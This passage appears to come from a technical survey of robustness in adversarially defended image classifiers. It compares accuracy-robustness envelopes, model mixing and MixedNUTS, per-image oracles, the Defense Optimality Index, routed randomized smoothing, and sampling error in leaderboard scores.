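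A real surplus can also be useless if a single model is more robust than the mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag mixed three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations made for the others but none of those made for itself, so the line was at about zero. The mixture kept 14.88% accuracy under the ARC attack, which is well above the line, but a single adversarially trained network of the same architecture keeps three times as much.

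### What random mixing costs

The system must store both models, although it runs only one for each image. Its answers are also random, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised systems from RobustBench, and such systems may be unacceptable in applications where someone may have to explain or repeat a decision.

Randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances, and the guarantee covers only one submission per image. Suppose an attacker perturbs an image to fool the undefended model in the equal mixture, then resubmits it until the attack succeeds. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97%. If the attacker needs only one success, the mixture is little better than no defence.

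*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to make a randomized classifier deterministic, which is to fix a number of random draws in advance and return the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack stays closely related to that of the random one. But this doesn't fill the gap for a mixture of two fixed models, A and B, because every draw is one or the other. Whenever they disagree, the vote goes to the one drawn more often, so the resulting classifier is the same as that model and lies at one end of the line.

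The average therefore describes a system's performance over many images and many draws. A single deterministic model with the same two accuracies may not exist.

### Curves that bulge beyond the hull

A fitted curve often bends outward between the points it passes through, and the proof does not cover the part beyond the hull. That part can be large. At 97% clean accuracy, a parabola through WideResNet-94-16, MixedNUTS and the undefended model (99.5% clean accuracy) gives a robust accuracy of 51%, while the hull gives about 40%. Choosing at random which model answers each input is enough to reach the hull's 40%. The other 11 or so points come from the choice of a parabola, and a different smooth curve through the same three models would give a different number.

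The proof doesn't even cover the straight lines between the corners of the curve that Su and colleagues drew through undefended ImageNet networks. That curve plots the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network, and choosing randomly between two networks doesn't average those sizes as it does accuracies.

A better model may well exist beyond the hull, but someone would have to build and measure it to show this.

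### Averaging outputs and voting

The obvious way to build an intermediate model is to run both models on every image and combine their outputs by a fixed rule. Early attempts at combining defences went badly. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations, all designed to detect perturbed images. One of them, feature squeezing, compared a network's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flagged the image if they differed too much. An attacker who knew about the defence could get past it, and the combined detector was not much stronger than its best component. Combining three unrelated detectors didn't help much either.

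This result is now of historical interest, since the defences involved were weak on their own and adversarial training has replaced them. It is also consistent with mixing, because averaging several robust accuracies near zero gives a value near zero. The more useful question today is what happens when the members are robust.

*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by adding their logits, the raw scores a network gives each class. With three networks of the same kind, trained from different starting points, the combined model was a little above the line. Three TRADES networks reached 56.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 54.08% for one, and three MART networks reached 55.7%, against 54.86%.

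With one TRADES network, one MART network and one trained with plain PGD, the sum's robust accuracy fell to 51.9%, below that of two of its members. The PGD network classified only 48.8% of the perturbed images correctly, against about 66% for the other two, and its scores for the wrong class were high enough to change the sum's prediction. Its own robust accuracy can't have been above 48.8%, so the three members averaged at most about 52.6%. The sum was therefore close to the line, and possibly below it.

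A majority vote among the same three networks did better, at 57.4%, because one network with extreme scores can't outweigh the other two. When Devvrit and colleagues chose the best three out of seven defences, the vote reached 59.8%. These figures are somewhat less certain than those for summed logits. A vote has no gradient for an attack to follow, so they had to invent new attacks to test it, and nobody had yet spent long trying to break the voting ensembles.

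Averaging the models' outputs can also give a result far below the line. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two points in a plane, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), both belonging to class 1. One classifier chooses class 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the other if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Each gets one point right with a score of 1 and the other wrong with a score of −3, and small enough perturbations don't change which point it gets right. If the points are equally common, both classifiers have 50% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and so does a random mixture of them. Averaging their scores gives x₁, which is negative at both points, so the combined classifier gets both wrong even without an attacker.

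### MixedNUTS

The most successful deterministic combinations on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard pair a robust network with an undefended one. A plain average of their output probabilities works only if the robust network has at least half the weight. Otherwise, the undefended network can determine the combined prediction on almost any attacked image, because undefended networks typically assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong class under attack.

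*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a robust network usually gives its top class a clear lead in probability over the next one when it is right, even under attack, and only a small lead when it is wrong, even on clean images. A small lead therefore suggests that the undefended network should determine the prediction.

MixedNUTS sharpens this signal. It rescales the robust network's logits to mean 0 and variance 1, adds a constant c, pushes negative values towards zero, raises the result to a power p while keeping its sign, and multiplies it by s. Large scores grow and small ones almost vanish, which widens the top class's lead when it is clear and shrinks it when it is narrow. The top class hardly ever changes. On CIFAR-10, the transformation lowered the robust network's own clean accuracy only from 93.27% to 93.25%.

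The system then turns these scores into probabilities and gives them a weight of α. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, entirely to the undefended network's chosen class. That class wins if the robust network's top class leads it by less than (1 − α)/α in probability. Otherwise, the robust network's class wins. On CIFAR-10, α was 0.999, so the threshold was about 0.001.

Bai and colleagues choose the numbers c, p, s and α using 1,000 images and no further training. They attack the robust network once, then try 512 combinations of c, p and s. They look for the combination that lets the undefended network correct the most mistakes on clean images while keeping about 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet).

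The table compares the results with the straight line between the two component networks, at the clean accuracy MixedNUTS reached. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Undefended network | Robust network | MixedNUTS | Robust accuracy on the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 21.9 |
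| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 38.6 |

MixedNUTS is 20 to 25 points above the line on all three datasets. A random mixture ignores the image when choosing a network, so it loses robust accuracy in proportion to the share of images it sends to the undefended one. MixedNUTS uses the image to determine which network to rely on, and loses only about a point of robust accuracy.

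A gain this large could mean that the attack was too weak, especially since part of the system has no usable gradient. Bai and colleagues attacked it through a differentiable substitute. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.97% when the attack took the gradient through the full transformation and 41.80% when part of the gradient bypassed it. This change to the attack lowered accuracy by only about one point, and a future attack would have to remove about 20 more to bring MixedNUTS down to the line. Most of the result also has theoretical support. If the robust network stays correct with a lead above the threshold for every allowed perturbation, the combined system must stay correct too, whatever the undefended network does.

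The reported accuracies include the images used to choose the settings. Excluding those images made little difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy slightly, to 81.20% clean and 57.93% robust, which is still far above the line.

MixedNUTS has to run both networks on every image. On CIFAR-10, it uses about 25% more computation than the robust network alone and stores nearly twice as many parameters. Extra size alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Bai and colleagues also trained a single TRADES network as large as a MixedNUTS system, and it did no better than a smaller one. But they suspect the training schedule didn't suit the larger size, so this is weak evidence about what a well-tuned large network could do.

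### Averaging weights

A developer can also average the weights of the two networks. If θ_A and θ_B are the lists of weights, the combined network uses pθ_A + (1 − p)θ_B. The result is one deterministic network that needs no more storage or computation to run than either original, and the developer can change p without retraining.

No result like the mixing proof holds for this kind of average, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network 1·r(1·x) − 1·r(−1·x) has two hidden units and outputs x. Listing the units in the opposite order gives the same function, −1·r(−1·x) + 1·r(1·x). But averaging the two networks unit by unit makes every weight zero, so the output is 0 for every x. If the sign of the output determines the class, averaging two perfect classifiers has produced one that can't tell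 the classes apart.

Methods that mix weights generally need networks with the same architecture and initialization, as Bai and colleagues note. This is partly because independently trained networks usually order their units differently. Two networks fine-tuned from one starting point meet the condition, but models at two arbitrary corners of a leaderboard envelope usually don't. WideResNet-94-16 and MixedNUTS, for example, don't have matching lists of weights to average. Even for a suitable pair, the averaged network may be below, on or above the line, and a developer has to attack it at each value of p to find out.

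## Picking the best model separately for each perturbation size or image

The envelopes so far compare models at one fixed perturbation budget. Researchers also plot robust accuracy against perturbation size, which gives each model a falling curve that starts at its clean accuracy. With several models on the same axes, one can draw an envelope by taking the highest curve at each size, or even pick the best model separately for every test image. Both constructions assume a defender who switches models using information that a real defender doesn't have, so both can show better overall robustness than any single model achieves.

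### Three ways to plot the same experiments

Salman and colleagues call their method for adversarially training smoothed classifiers SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10 they tried four noise levels σ, four training budgets, two attacks to train against, and several choices for the number of attack steps and noise samples. They plot certified accuracy against ℓ2 radius in three panels.

The left panel shows a per-radius envelope, which is the best certified accuracy at each radius over all the experiments. The middle panel shows a separate envelope for each noise level, so σ stays fixed along a curve while the other settings may change from one radius to the next. The right panel shows one representative model per noise level, so each curve belongs to a single classifier that someone could run.

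Salman and colleagues helpfully print all three panels, so a reader can see how much of the left-hand curve comes from switching models. SmoothAdv beats the earlier models of Cohen and colleagues overall in every panel, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the switching. But the right-hand panel also shows that the SmoothAdv models are sometimes slightly less accurate than the earlier ones at radius 0, as Salman and colleagues point out.

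Three of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models are enough to show what a per-radius envelope does. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent, as Salman and colleagues list them:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Per-radius envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 57 | 44 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 46 | 38 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 37 | 33 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 29 | 26 | 29 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
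| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

No single classifier achieves both the 67% accuracy on clean images and the 12% at radius 3.0 shown in the last column. The only model that certifies any images at radius 3.0 gets 44% of clean images right.

The zeros come from the finite number of votes. Even if all 100,000 votes on an image agree, they show only that the top class has a probability of at least about 0.99993, with an allowed failure probability of 0.001. That limits the certified radius to roughly 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. The curve for each noise level therefore drops to zero at some radius, and a per-radius envelope switches to the next model before that happens.

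Fixing the noise level doesn't remove the problem. Two of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models use σ = 0.50 and differ only in training budget. The model trained with a budget of 0.25 has 65% clean accuracy and 9% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, while the one trained with a budget of 2.0 has 47% and 24%. Their curves cross between radii 0.5 and 0.75. An envelope through these two models has 65% clean accuracy and 24% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, although neither model achieves both.

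A simple remedy is to print each model's clean accuracy beside its certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues do this in an appendix. Among their CIFAR-10 models trained without extra data, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 73%, from a model with 85% clean accuracy. At radius 0.75 it is 48%, from a model with 75% clean accuracy, and at radius 2.25 it is 16%, from a model with 44% clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues put the same information in their first table, together with the noise level. These extra columns reveal what seems to be an error in one row. The row lists the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under the σ = 0.50 model, with 57% clean accuracy, but that model can't certify a radius of 2.0. In Salman and colleagues' tables, the 19% belongs to the σ = 1.00 model, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

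A developer who knows in advance which perturbation size matters can use the per-radius envelope to find and deploy the best model for that size. But different points on the envelope can come from different models, so it is a mistake to read two of them as properties of the same system.

### Picking the best model for each image

Now imagine a defender who knows, for each test image, which model in the collection resists attack best. This defender is the per-image oracle. Let s_{m,i}(ε) be 1 if model m classifies image i correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε, and 0 otherwise. For any single model k,

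$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{k,i}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\max_{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{m,i}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{m}s_{m,i}(\varepsilon).$$

The left side is the robust accuracy of model k, the middle is the per-radius envelope at ε, and the right side is the oracle.

The first inequality holds because k is one of the models in the maximum. For the second, each model's value s_{m,i} on an image is at most the largest value any model has on that image, so its average over all images is at most the average of those largest values. This is true of every model, including the best one. The proof holds for any training method and any perturbation norm.

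The first inequality is an equality at every ε only if k is the best model at every perturbation size. The second is an equality at a given ε only if the best model at that ε resists attack on every image where any other model does. Neither condition is likely to hold in a varied collection of models.

The gap between the envelope and the oracle can be large even at one perturbation size. Take four images and two models:

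| Image | Model A resists attack | Model B resists attack | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |

Each model has 50% robust accuracy, so the envelope is at 50%, while the oracle scores 100%. Choosing a model at random for each image gives 50% on average. To do better, a system has to tell images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4, even after an attacker has changed them.

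Useless models can also raise the oracle's accuracy. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is correct on every picture of a cat, whatever the perturbation. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so ten such classifiers, one per class, have 10% robust accuracy each. Their per-radius envelope is flat at 10%, but their oracle has 100% accuracy at every perturbation size. Two of the models in Salman and colleagues' tables score exactly 10% at every radius that their noise level can certify, which suggests that training collapsed and they give every image the same label. If a collection includes such models, its oracle accuracy partly measures how many of the classes their labels cover.

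A leaderboard's totals aren't enough to compute the oracle's robust accuracy, because it depends on which images each model gets right. For two models, it lies between the higher of their robust accuracies and the sum of the two, capped at 100%. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, MixedNUTS has 69.71% robust accuracy and WideResNet-94-16 has 73.71%, so their oracle's could be anywhere from 73.71% to 100%.

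The oracle is not a ceiling on everything that one could build from the same models, however. It commits to one model per image and counts the image as lost if any perturbation fools that model. Suppose one perturbation of an image fools only A and another fools only B, and every other perturbation leaves at least one of them correct. The oracle loses this image. A system that looked at the perturbed picture and always picked a model that was right about it would get the image right every time. In symbols, with r_m(δ) equal to 1 if model m is right under perturbation δ and 0 if it is wrong,

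$$\max_{m}\min_{\delta}r_m(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\max_{m}r_m(\delta).$$

The left side is the oracle's score on the image, and the right side is the score this better-informed system would get. Nobody knows how to build such a system in general, but one could exist, so a score above the oracle's is not necessarily impossible.

### A defence index based on the oracle

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, rank defences by comparing them with the per-image oracle. They tested 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each dataset. For every model f and image x, they ran a set of attacks to search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer. The size of the smallest one they found is d(x; f), which is zero if the model misclassifies the image without an attack.

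A model's robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a distance greater than ε. The defence frontier replaces each image's distance with the largest one that any model in the pool achieves:

$$d^{\star}(x)=\max_{f}\,d(x;f).$$

The paper's abstract describes the frontier as the maximum robustness across the models "at each perturbation size", which sounds like a per-radius envelope. But the equation takes the maximum separately for each image, and Scionis and colleagues call the result an oracle model. By the inequality above, the oracle is at least as high as the per-radius envelope, and it is usually higher.

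They then define the Defense Optimality Index as a ratio of areas under curves of robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho^{\star}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Here ρ_f is the model's curve, ρ* is the oracle's, and ε_max is the perturbation size at which the oracle's curve reaches zero. An index of 100% means that the model matches the oracle at every perturbation size.

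The index equals the model's average distance divided by the oracle's. Each of the n images raises the curve by 1/n from zero up to its distance d, which adds d/n to the area under the curve, so the total area is the average distance. A score of 80% means that the average perturbation needed to fool the model is 20% smaller than the average needed to fool the best model for each image.

On CIFAR-10, the best scores are 87.7% for ℓ∞ perturbations, 82.0% for ℓ2, 81.9% for ℓ1 and 72.2% for ℓ0. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes, however much each one changes.) Even the best single model is thus 12% to 28% short of the oracle. Four different models hold these records, and each had trained against the norm in which it wins. The table gives their scores in all four norms, in per cent:

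| Best model for | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |

The diagonal is an envelope over norms, so it overstates how well any one model performs, just as an envelope over radii does. A defender who can't predict the type of perturbation has to choose a single model (one row). This choice is easier on ImageNet, where one model has the highest index for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 (73.8%, 81.6% and 86.3%) and scores 79.5% for ℓ∞, compared with 83.9% for the best model.

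The shortfall from the oracle can arise because no model is best at every perturbation size, or because different models resist attack on different images at the same size. The index combines both effects. Readers could separate the two if Scionis and colleagues also reported the area under the per-radius envelope, which takes the best model's accuracy at each perturbation size.

Models' robustness curves can cross, so the best model can depend on the perturbation size. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places over the range. For ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. In one CIFAR-10 pair, the first model has 70.3% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the second has 58.9%. The order reverses at larger budgets, so someone worried about larger perturbations would prefer the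 second model. Over the whole range, the second model also has a slightly higher index, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

An index over all perturbation sizes avoids choosing a budget, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter. An image that needs a very large perturbation adds as much to the average as several images that need moderate ones. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest ℓ∞ index has 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Another model's index is almost four points lower, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 67.9%, so it is the better choice if that is the relevant budget. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations, and they advise developers to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

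### How the pool affects the index

The oracle depends on which models are in the pool. A model alone in the pool would score 100%. Adding a model can only raise the oracle, so it can only lower the scores of the models already there. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released a fixed pool so that researchers can measure future defences against the same frontier.

The order of the models is more reliable than their scores. The index divides every model's average distance by the same number, so it ranks the models by average distance. If the measured distances stay fixed, adding or removing a model never changes the order of the others. A score such as 82% means little without the list of models used to compute it, and it is not evidence that a known method could make up the remaining 18%.

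Scores can also change with the strength of the attack. Scionis and colleagues ran their attacks with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. For ℓ0 perturbations, one CIFAR-10 model's score rose from 60.8% at the lowest limit to 64.6% at the highest. The model can't have become more robust, since the stronger attack includes the weaker one and can't find larger perturbations. The oracle's average distance must therefore have dropped by about 6% or more, because the stronger attack found smaller perturbations for models that had looked robust. In the other three norms, no score changed by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

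### Why an attacker can use an envelope

Researchers also draw envelopes over attacks, and these are much less misleading. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They then traced the lowest accuracy that any attack left the model with at each level of the attacker's budget, which included computation as well as perturbation size. They use the result, called the Pareto Ensemble Attack, as a bound on what any individual attack can achieve. Which attacks came closest to it depended heavily on the dataset, on whether the model was adversarially trained, and on which part of the budget the attacker was trying to limit.

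A real attacker can do what this envelope describes. Someone with a copy of the model can run every attack on an image, check which perturbations produce a wrong answer, and submit one that does. The check is easy because the attacker knows the correct label, and failed attempts on the private copy take only computing time. The attacker can also switch attacks from one image to the next, so the per-image minimum over attacks is attainable too. The resulting accuracy is at or below the per-budget envelope, by the ordering proof with "max" and "min" exchanged.

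AutoAttack already works this way on a small scale, by running four attacks in sequence. Scionis and colleagues define an attack frontier as the smallest distance that any attack in their pool finds for each image, and then build combinations of attacks that approximate it with less computation. They score each combination by how much it lowers the area under a model's curve, as a percentage of the full pool's reduction. On 13 defended models that they had not used to design the combinations, the 12,000-query combinations averaged 98.9% for ℓ1 and 99.6% for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of the defence index, which uses a different scale. But unlike the oracle defender, the attack combinations are procedures that anyone with the model can run.

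An attacker needs a copy of the model, or many queries to it, to check which perturbation works. If the attacker gets only one blind attempt, the envelope over attacks overstates the threat, just as an envelope over models overstates the defence.

The defender is in a worse position for two reasons. The defender doesn't know the correct label, so they can't check which of several models is right. They also have to choose a model based on the image they receive, which the attacker has already changed with the selection rule in mind.

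Such a rule is called a router. In the four-image example, a router that sends images 1 and 2 to model A and images 3 and 4 to model B classifies every image correctly as long as the attacker can't influence the router. If a small perturbation can make it send image 1 to model B, the attacker can look for one that also makes model B misclassify the image. If this works on all four images, the system's robust accuracy is zero, although each model alone has 50%. A router is itself a classifier whose classes are the models, and it needs its own defence.

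### A router with its own certificate

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) introduces a router of this kind for smoothed classifiers. Standard smoothing uses the same σ for every image. Sun and colleagues found that the σ with the largest certified radius varies widely between images, so choosing σ per image can increase the radius.

Certifying each image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius gives no valid guarantee, because each certificate covers a single classifier and the method can switch classifiers when the image changes. Suppose the classifier with σ = 1.0 is certified to answer "cat" within a distance of 1.5 from an image. On a slightly perturbed copy of that image, the method might pick σ = 0.25 instead, and the classifier with σ = 0.25 might answer "dog".

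Sun and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if the choice of σ stays constant around the image. If the choice is constant within a distance R_σ, and the classifier with that σ keeps its answer within a distance R_c, the whole system keeps its answer within

$$R=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c).$$

Some earlier methods kept σ constant by dividing the space of images into regions and storing those regions as test images arrived, so the prediction for one image depended on the images before it. Sun and colleagues avoid this by making the router a smoothed classifier too, whose classes are the noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The usual smoothing certificate then gives R_σ. Once the router has chosen σ, a diffusion model removes most of the added noise and a second network classifies the image using that σ.

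To train the router on CIFAR-10, they estimated the certified radius of each training image at all three noise levels. The training labels give more weight to noise levels with larger radii, instead of putting all the weight on the best one, because some wrong choices matter more than others. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces the certified radius from 1.6 to 0, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it reduces the radius only from 0.4 to 0.3.

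The first version uses an existing classifier without further training, which makes it a clean test of whether one system can reach the per-radius envelope. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Per-radius envelope | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61 | 73.49 | 47.98 | 86.61 | 68.34 |
| 0.5 | 57.02 | 49.46 | 32.17 | 57.02 | 41.28 |
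| 0.75 | 35.30 | 38.20 | 25.16 | 38.20 | 29.01 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 28.58 | 19.34 | 28.58 | 19.85 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 19.54 | 14.49 | 19.54 | 12.73 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 11.22 | 10.30 | 11.22 | 7.62 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.32 | 7.32 | 4.73 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.89 | 4.89 | 3.54 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.83 |

The router is below the envelope at every radius in the table, reaching between 65% and 85% of its height. (An appendix gives 69.34% instead of 68.34% at radius 0, which doesn't affect these comparisons.) The router is also below the plain σ = 0.5 model at every radius up to 1.5, but unlike that model, it still certifies some images at radius 1.75 and beyond. Compared with σ = 1.0, it is much more accurate at small radii and somewhat less accurate from 1.25 on. Sun and colleagues call this a superior trade-off. No single noise level offers it, but a user who doesn't care about radii above 1.5 would do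 better with σ = 0.5 and no router.

Sun and colleagues found that the router sometimes picked a poor noise level, and sometimes picked a good one but failed to certify the choice over a large enough distance. Training the router to keep its choice steady under noise left fewer images limited by R_σ, but also made it pick the best noise level less often. The system then did slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones, so the router has its own accuracy-robustness trade-off. Splitting the allowed failure probability between the two certificates has almost no effect by comparison, lowering a radius from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of their examples.

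### The fine-tuned version

Sun and colleagues then trained the classifier for another 15 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, using the noise levels the router picks, and retrained the router for the new classifier. Together, these steps improved the results at every radius. The fine-tuned system reaches 70.53% at radius 0 and 45.27% at 0.5, still well below the envelope of the original models. At larger radii it is above that envelope, with 8.83% against 7.32% at radius 1.75, 6.65% against 4.89% at 2.0, and 3.14% against 2.15% at 2.5.

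The fine-tuned system's classifier had extra training on noisy images that the classifiers behind the envelope didn't get, so this comparison doesn't show that routing beats the envelope where it matters most for robustness. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which such fine-tuning significantly improved ordinary smoothed classifiers. A fair test would fine-tune the classifier separately at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with the same effort, and draw a new envelope through the three results. The new envelope would probably be higher than the current one.

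There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that routing alone produced the gain. With fixed classifiers, the system's certified radius on an image is at most R_c for the chosen σ, and so at most the largest R_c over all the noise levels. Apart from sampling error, the router's certified accuracy therefore can't exceed that of the per-image oracle over the same classifiers. The router could in principle beat the per-radius envelope, which is lower than the oracle, but the version without fine-tuning never came close to doing so on CIFAR-10.

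On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 as the choices, even fine-tuning wasn't enough. The original classifier's envelope is 74.4% at radius 0, 52.4% at radius 1.0 and 24.0% at radius 2.0. The router without fine-tuning reaches 67.8%, 40.4% and 15.6%, and the fine-tuned system 74.0%, 48.0% and 17.0%. At radii 0.5 and 1.5 the fine-tuned system is also below the envelope, by 3.8 and 1.2 points. Here the envelope had the disadvantage of less training and still came out ahead at all five radii. (On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues did not retrain the router after fine-tuning, because of the cost, so a better result may be possible.)

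The router does better against Multiscale, a method by Jeong and Shin that also adapts the noise level. Multiscale tries the noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that certifies the image. It also had extra training, but of its denoiser rather than its classifier. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned router has higher certified accuracy from radius 0.25 upwards (for example, 45.27% against 39.15% at radius 0.5), while Multiscale has higher clean accuracy (76.51% against 70.53%). Certifying an image with routing takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing, so routing is practical for anyone who can already run smoothing.

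Sun and colleagues also tried different sets of noise levels, again without fine-tuning. The router did better at every radius up to 1.5 with only 0.25 and 0.5 to choose from than with all three levels, but it certified nothing from 1.75 on. When they added a fourth level, 0.75, to the original three, certified accuracy fell at every radius they list, including from 41.28% to 35.03% at radius 0.5. Adding a model never makes an envelope or an oracle worse, because either can ignore it. But Sun and colleagues suspect that the extra option made the best noise level harder for the router to predict and its choice harder to certify.

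## How measurement error decides which models set the envelope

Adding a model to a collection never lowers the envelope, but measurement error can raise it. A model becomes a corner of the envelope when its measured accuracies are high, either because the model is good or because the measurements are too high. Some of the error is due to chance, since every test set is a limited sample of images. Weak attacks usually distort the envelope more, because they overstate the robust accuracy of some defences by far more than others.

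### Why the best score tends to be too high

Suppose a model's true robust accuracy, averaged over the whole distribution of images, is p. On a test set of n randomly drawn images, each image counts as 1 or 0, so the measured accuracy varies from one test set to another with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

WideResNet-94-16 has 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, with a binomial standard error of 0.44 percentage points. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 1.4 points on 1,000 images, the number Scionis and colleagues used for each dataset, and 4.4 points on 100 images, the number behind Zimmer and colleagues' robust figures.

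For a single model, the measurement is about as likely to be too low as too high. The best of several scores is different. If ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 73% and their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above 73%. (This is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution.) On 10,000 images the excess is about 0.7 points, and on 1,000 images it is 2.2. In general, for measured accuracies r̂ᵢ,

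$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat r_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_i\big],$$

because on every test set the highest score is at least as high as the score of the model that is truly best.

The staircase is a maximum of this kind at every required clean accuracy, so chance pushes it upwards. The size of this effect depends on how many models are close to the top, because a model far below the best will almost never score highest by chance. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, only two defended models have at least 94% clean accuracy, so chance can raise the staircase only a little there.

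### Models tested on the same images

The ten models in the example had independent errors, but models on a leaderboard share a test set. If it happens to contain many easy images, every score goes up together, and this doesn't help any one model to overtake the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The score of model k is then

$$\hat r_k = p+\mathrm{SE}\,\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,W_k\big),$$

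where Z is the luck that all models share and W_k is the luck of model k alone, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the W_k differ between models, so only they affect which one wins. The expected excess of the best score therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

One can estimate ρ from how often two models are both right or both wrong. If both have accuracy p, they differ on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the images, so 1 − ρ is the observed rate of difference divided by the rate for independent models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the predictions of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That gives 1 − ρ = 0.15/0.38, so ρ is about 0.6.

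They also compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automatic search over architectures. These had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and matched on 97.5% of images. Independent networks with that accuracy would already match on 93.8%, so ρ is again about 0.6, even though the networks match on a much larger share of images than on ImageNet.

With ρ = 0.6 the factor is 0.63. The table gives the expected excess of the best score when all models have a true accuracy of about 73%, in percentage points:

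| Equally good models | 10,000 images, independent errors | 10,000 images, ρ = 0.6 | 1,000 images, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 2.23 |

These correlations come from undefended networks on ordinary images, and they could be different for defended networks under attack. They would have to be very different for chance to explain the lead at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. WideResNet-94-16 has 2.12 points more robust accuracy than WideResNet-82-8, the next most robust model that isn't a modification of it. With ρ = 0.6, the standard error of that difference is about 0.39 points, so the lead is more than five standard errors. Sampling error is a greater concern for an envelope drawn from 1,000 images or fewer.

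### A small error can create a false corner

Chance has a larger effect on which models are corners than on the height of the curve. Adaptive Smoothing is a corner of the CIFAR-10 envelope because it classifies four more clean images correctly than MixedNUTS. Even if only 16 of the 10,000 images were classified correctly by one model and incorrectly by the other, the standard error of the difference would be four images. A new test set could easily reverse the order, and MixedNUTS would then dominate Adaptive Smoothing.

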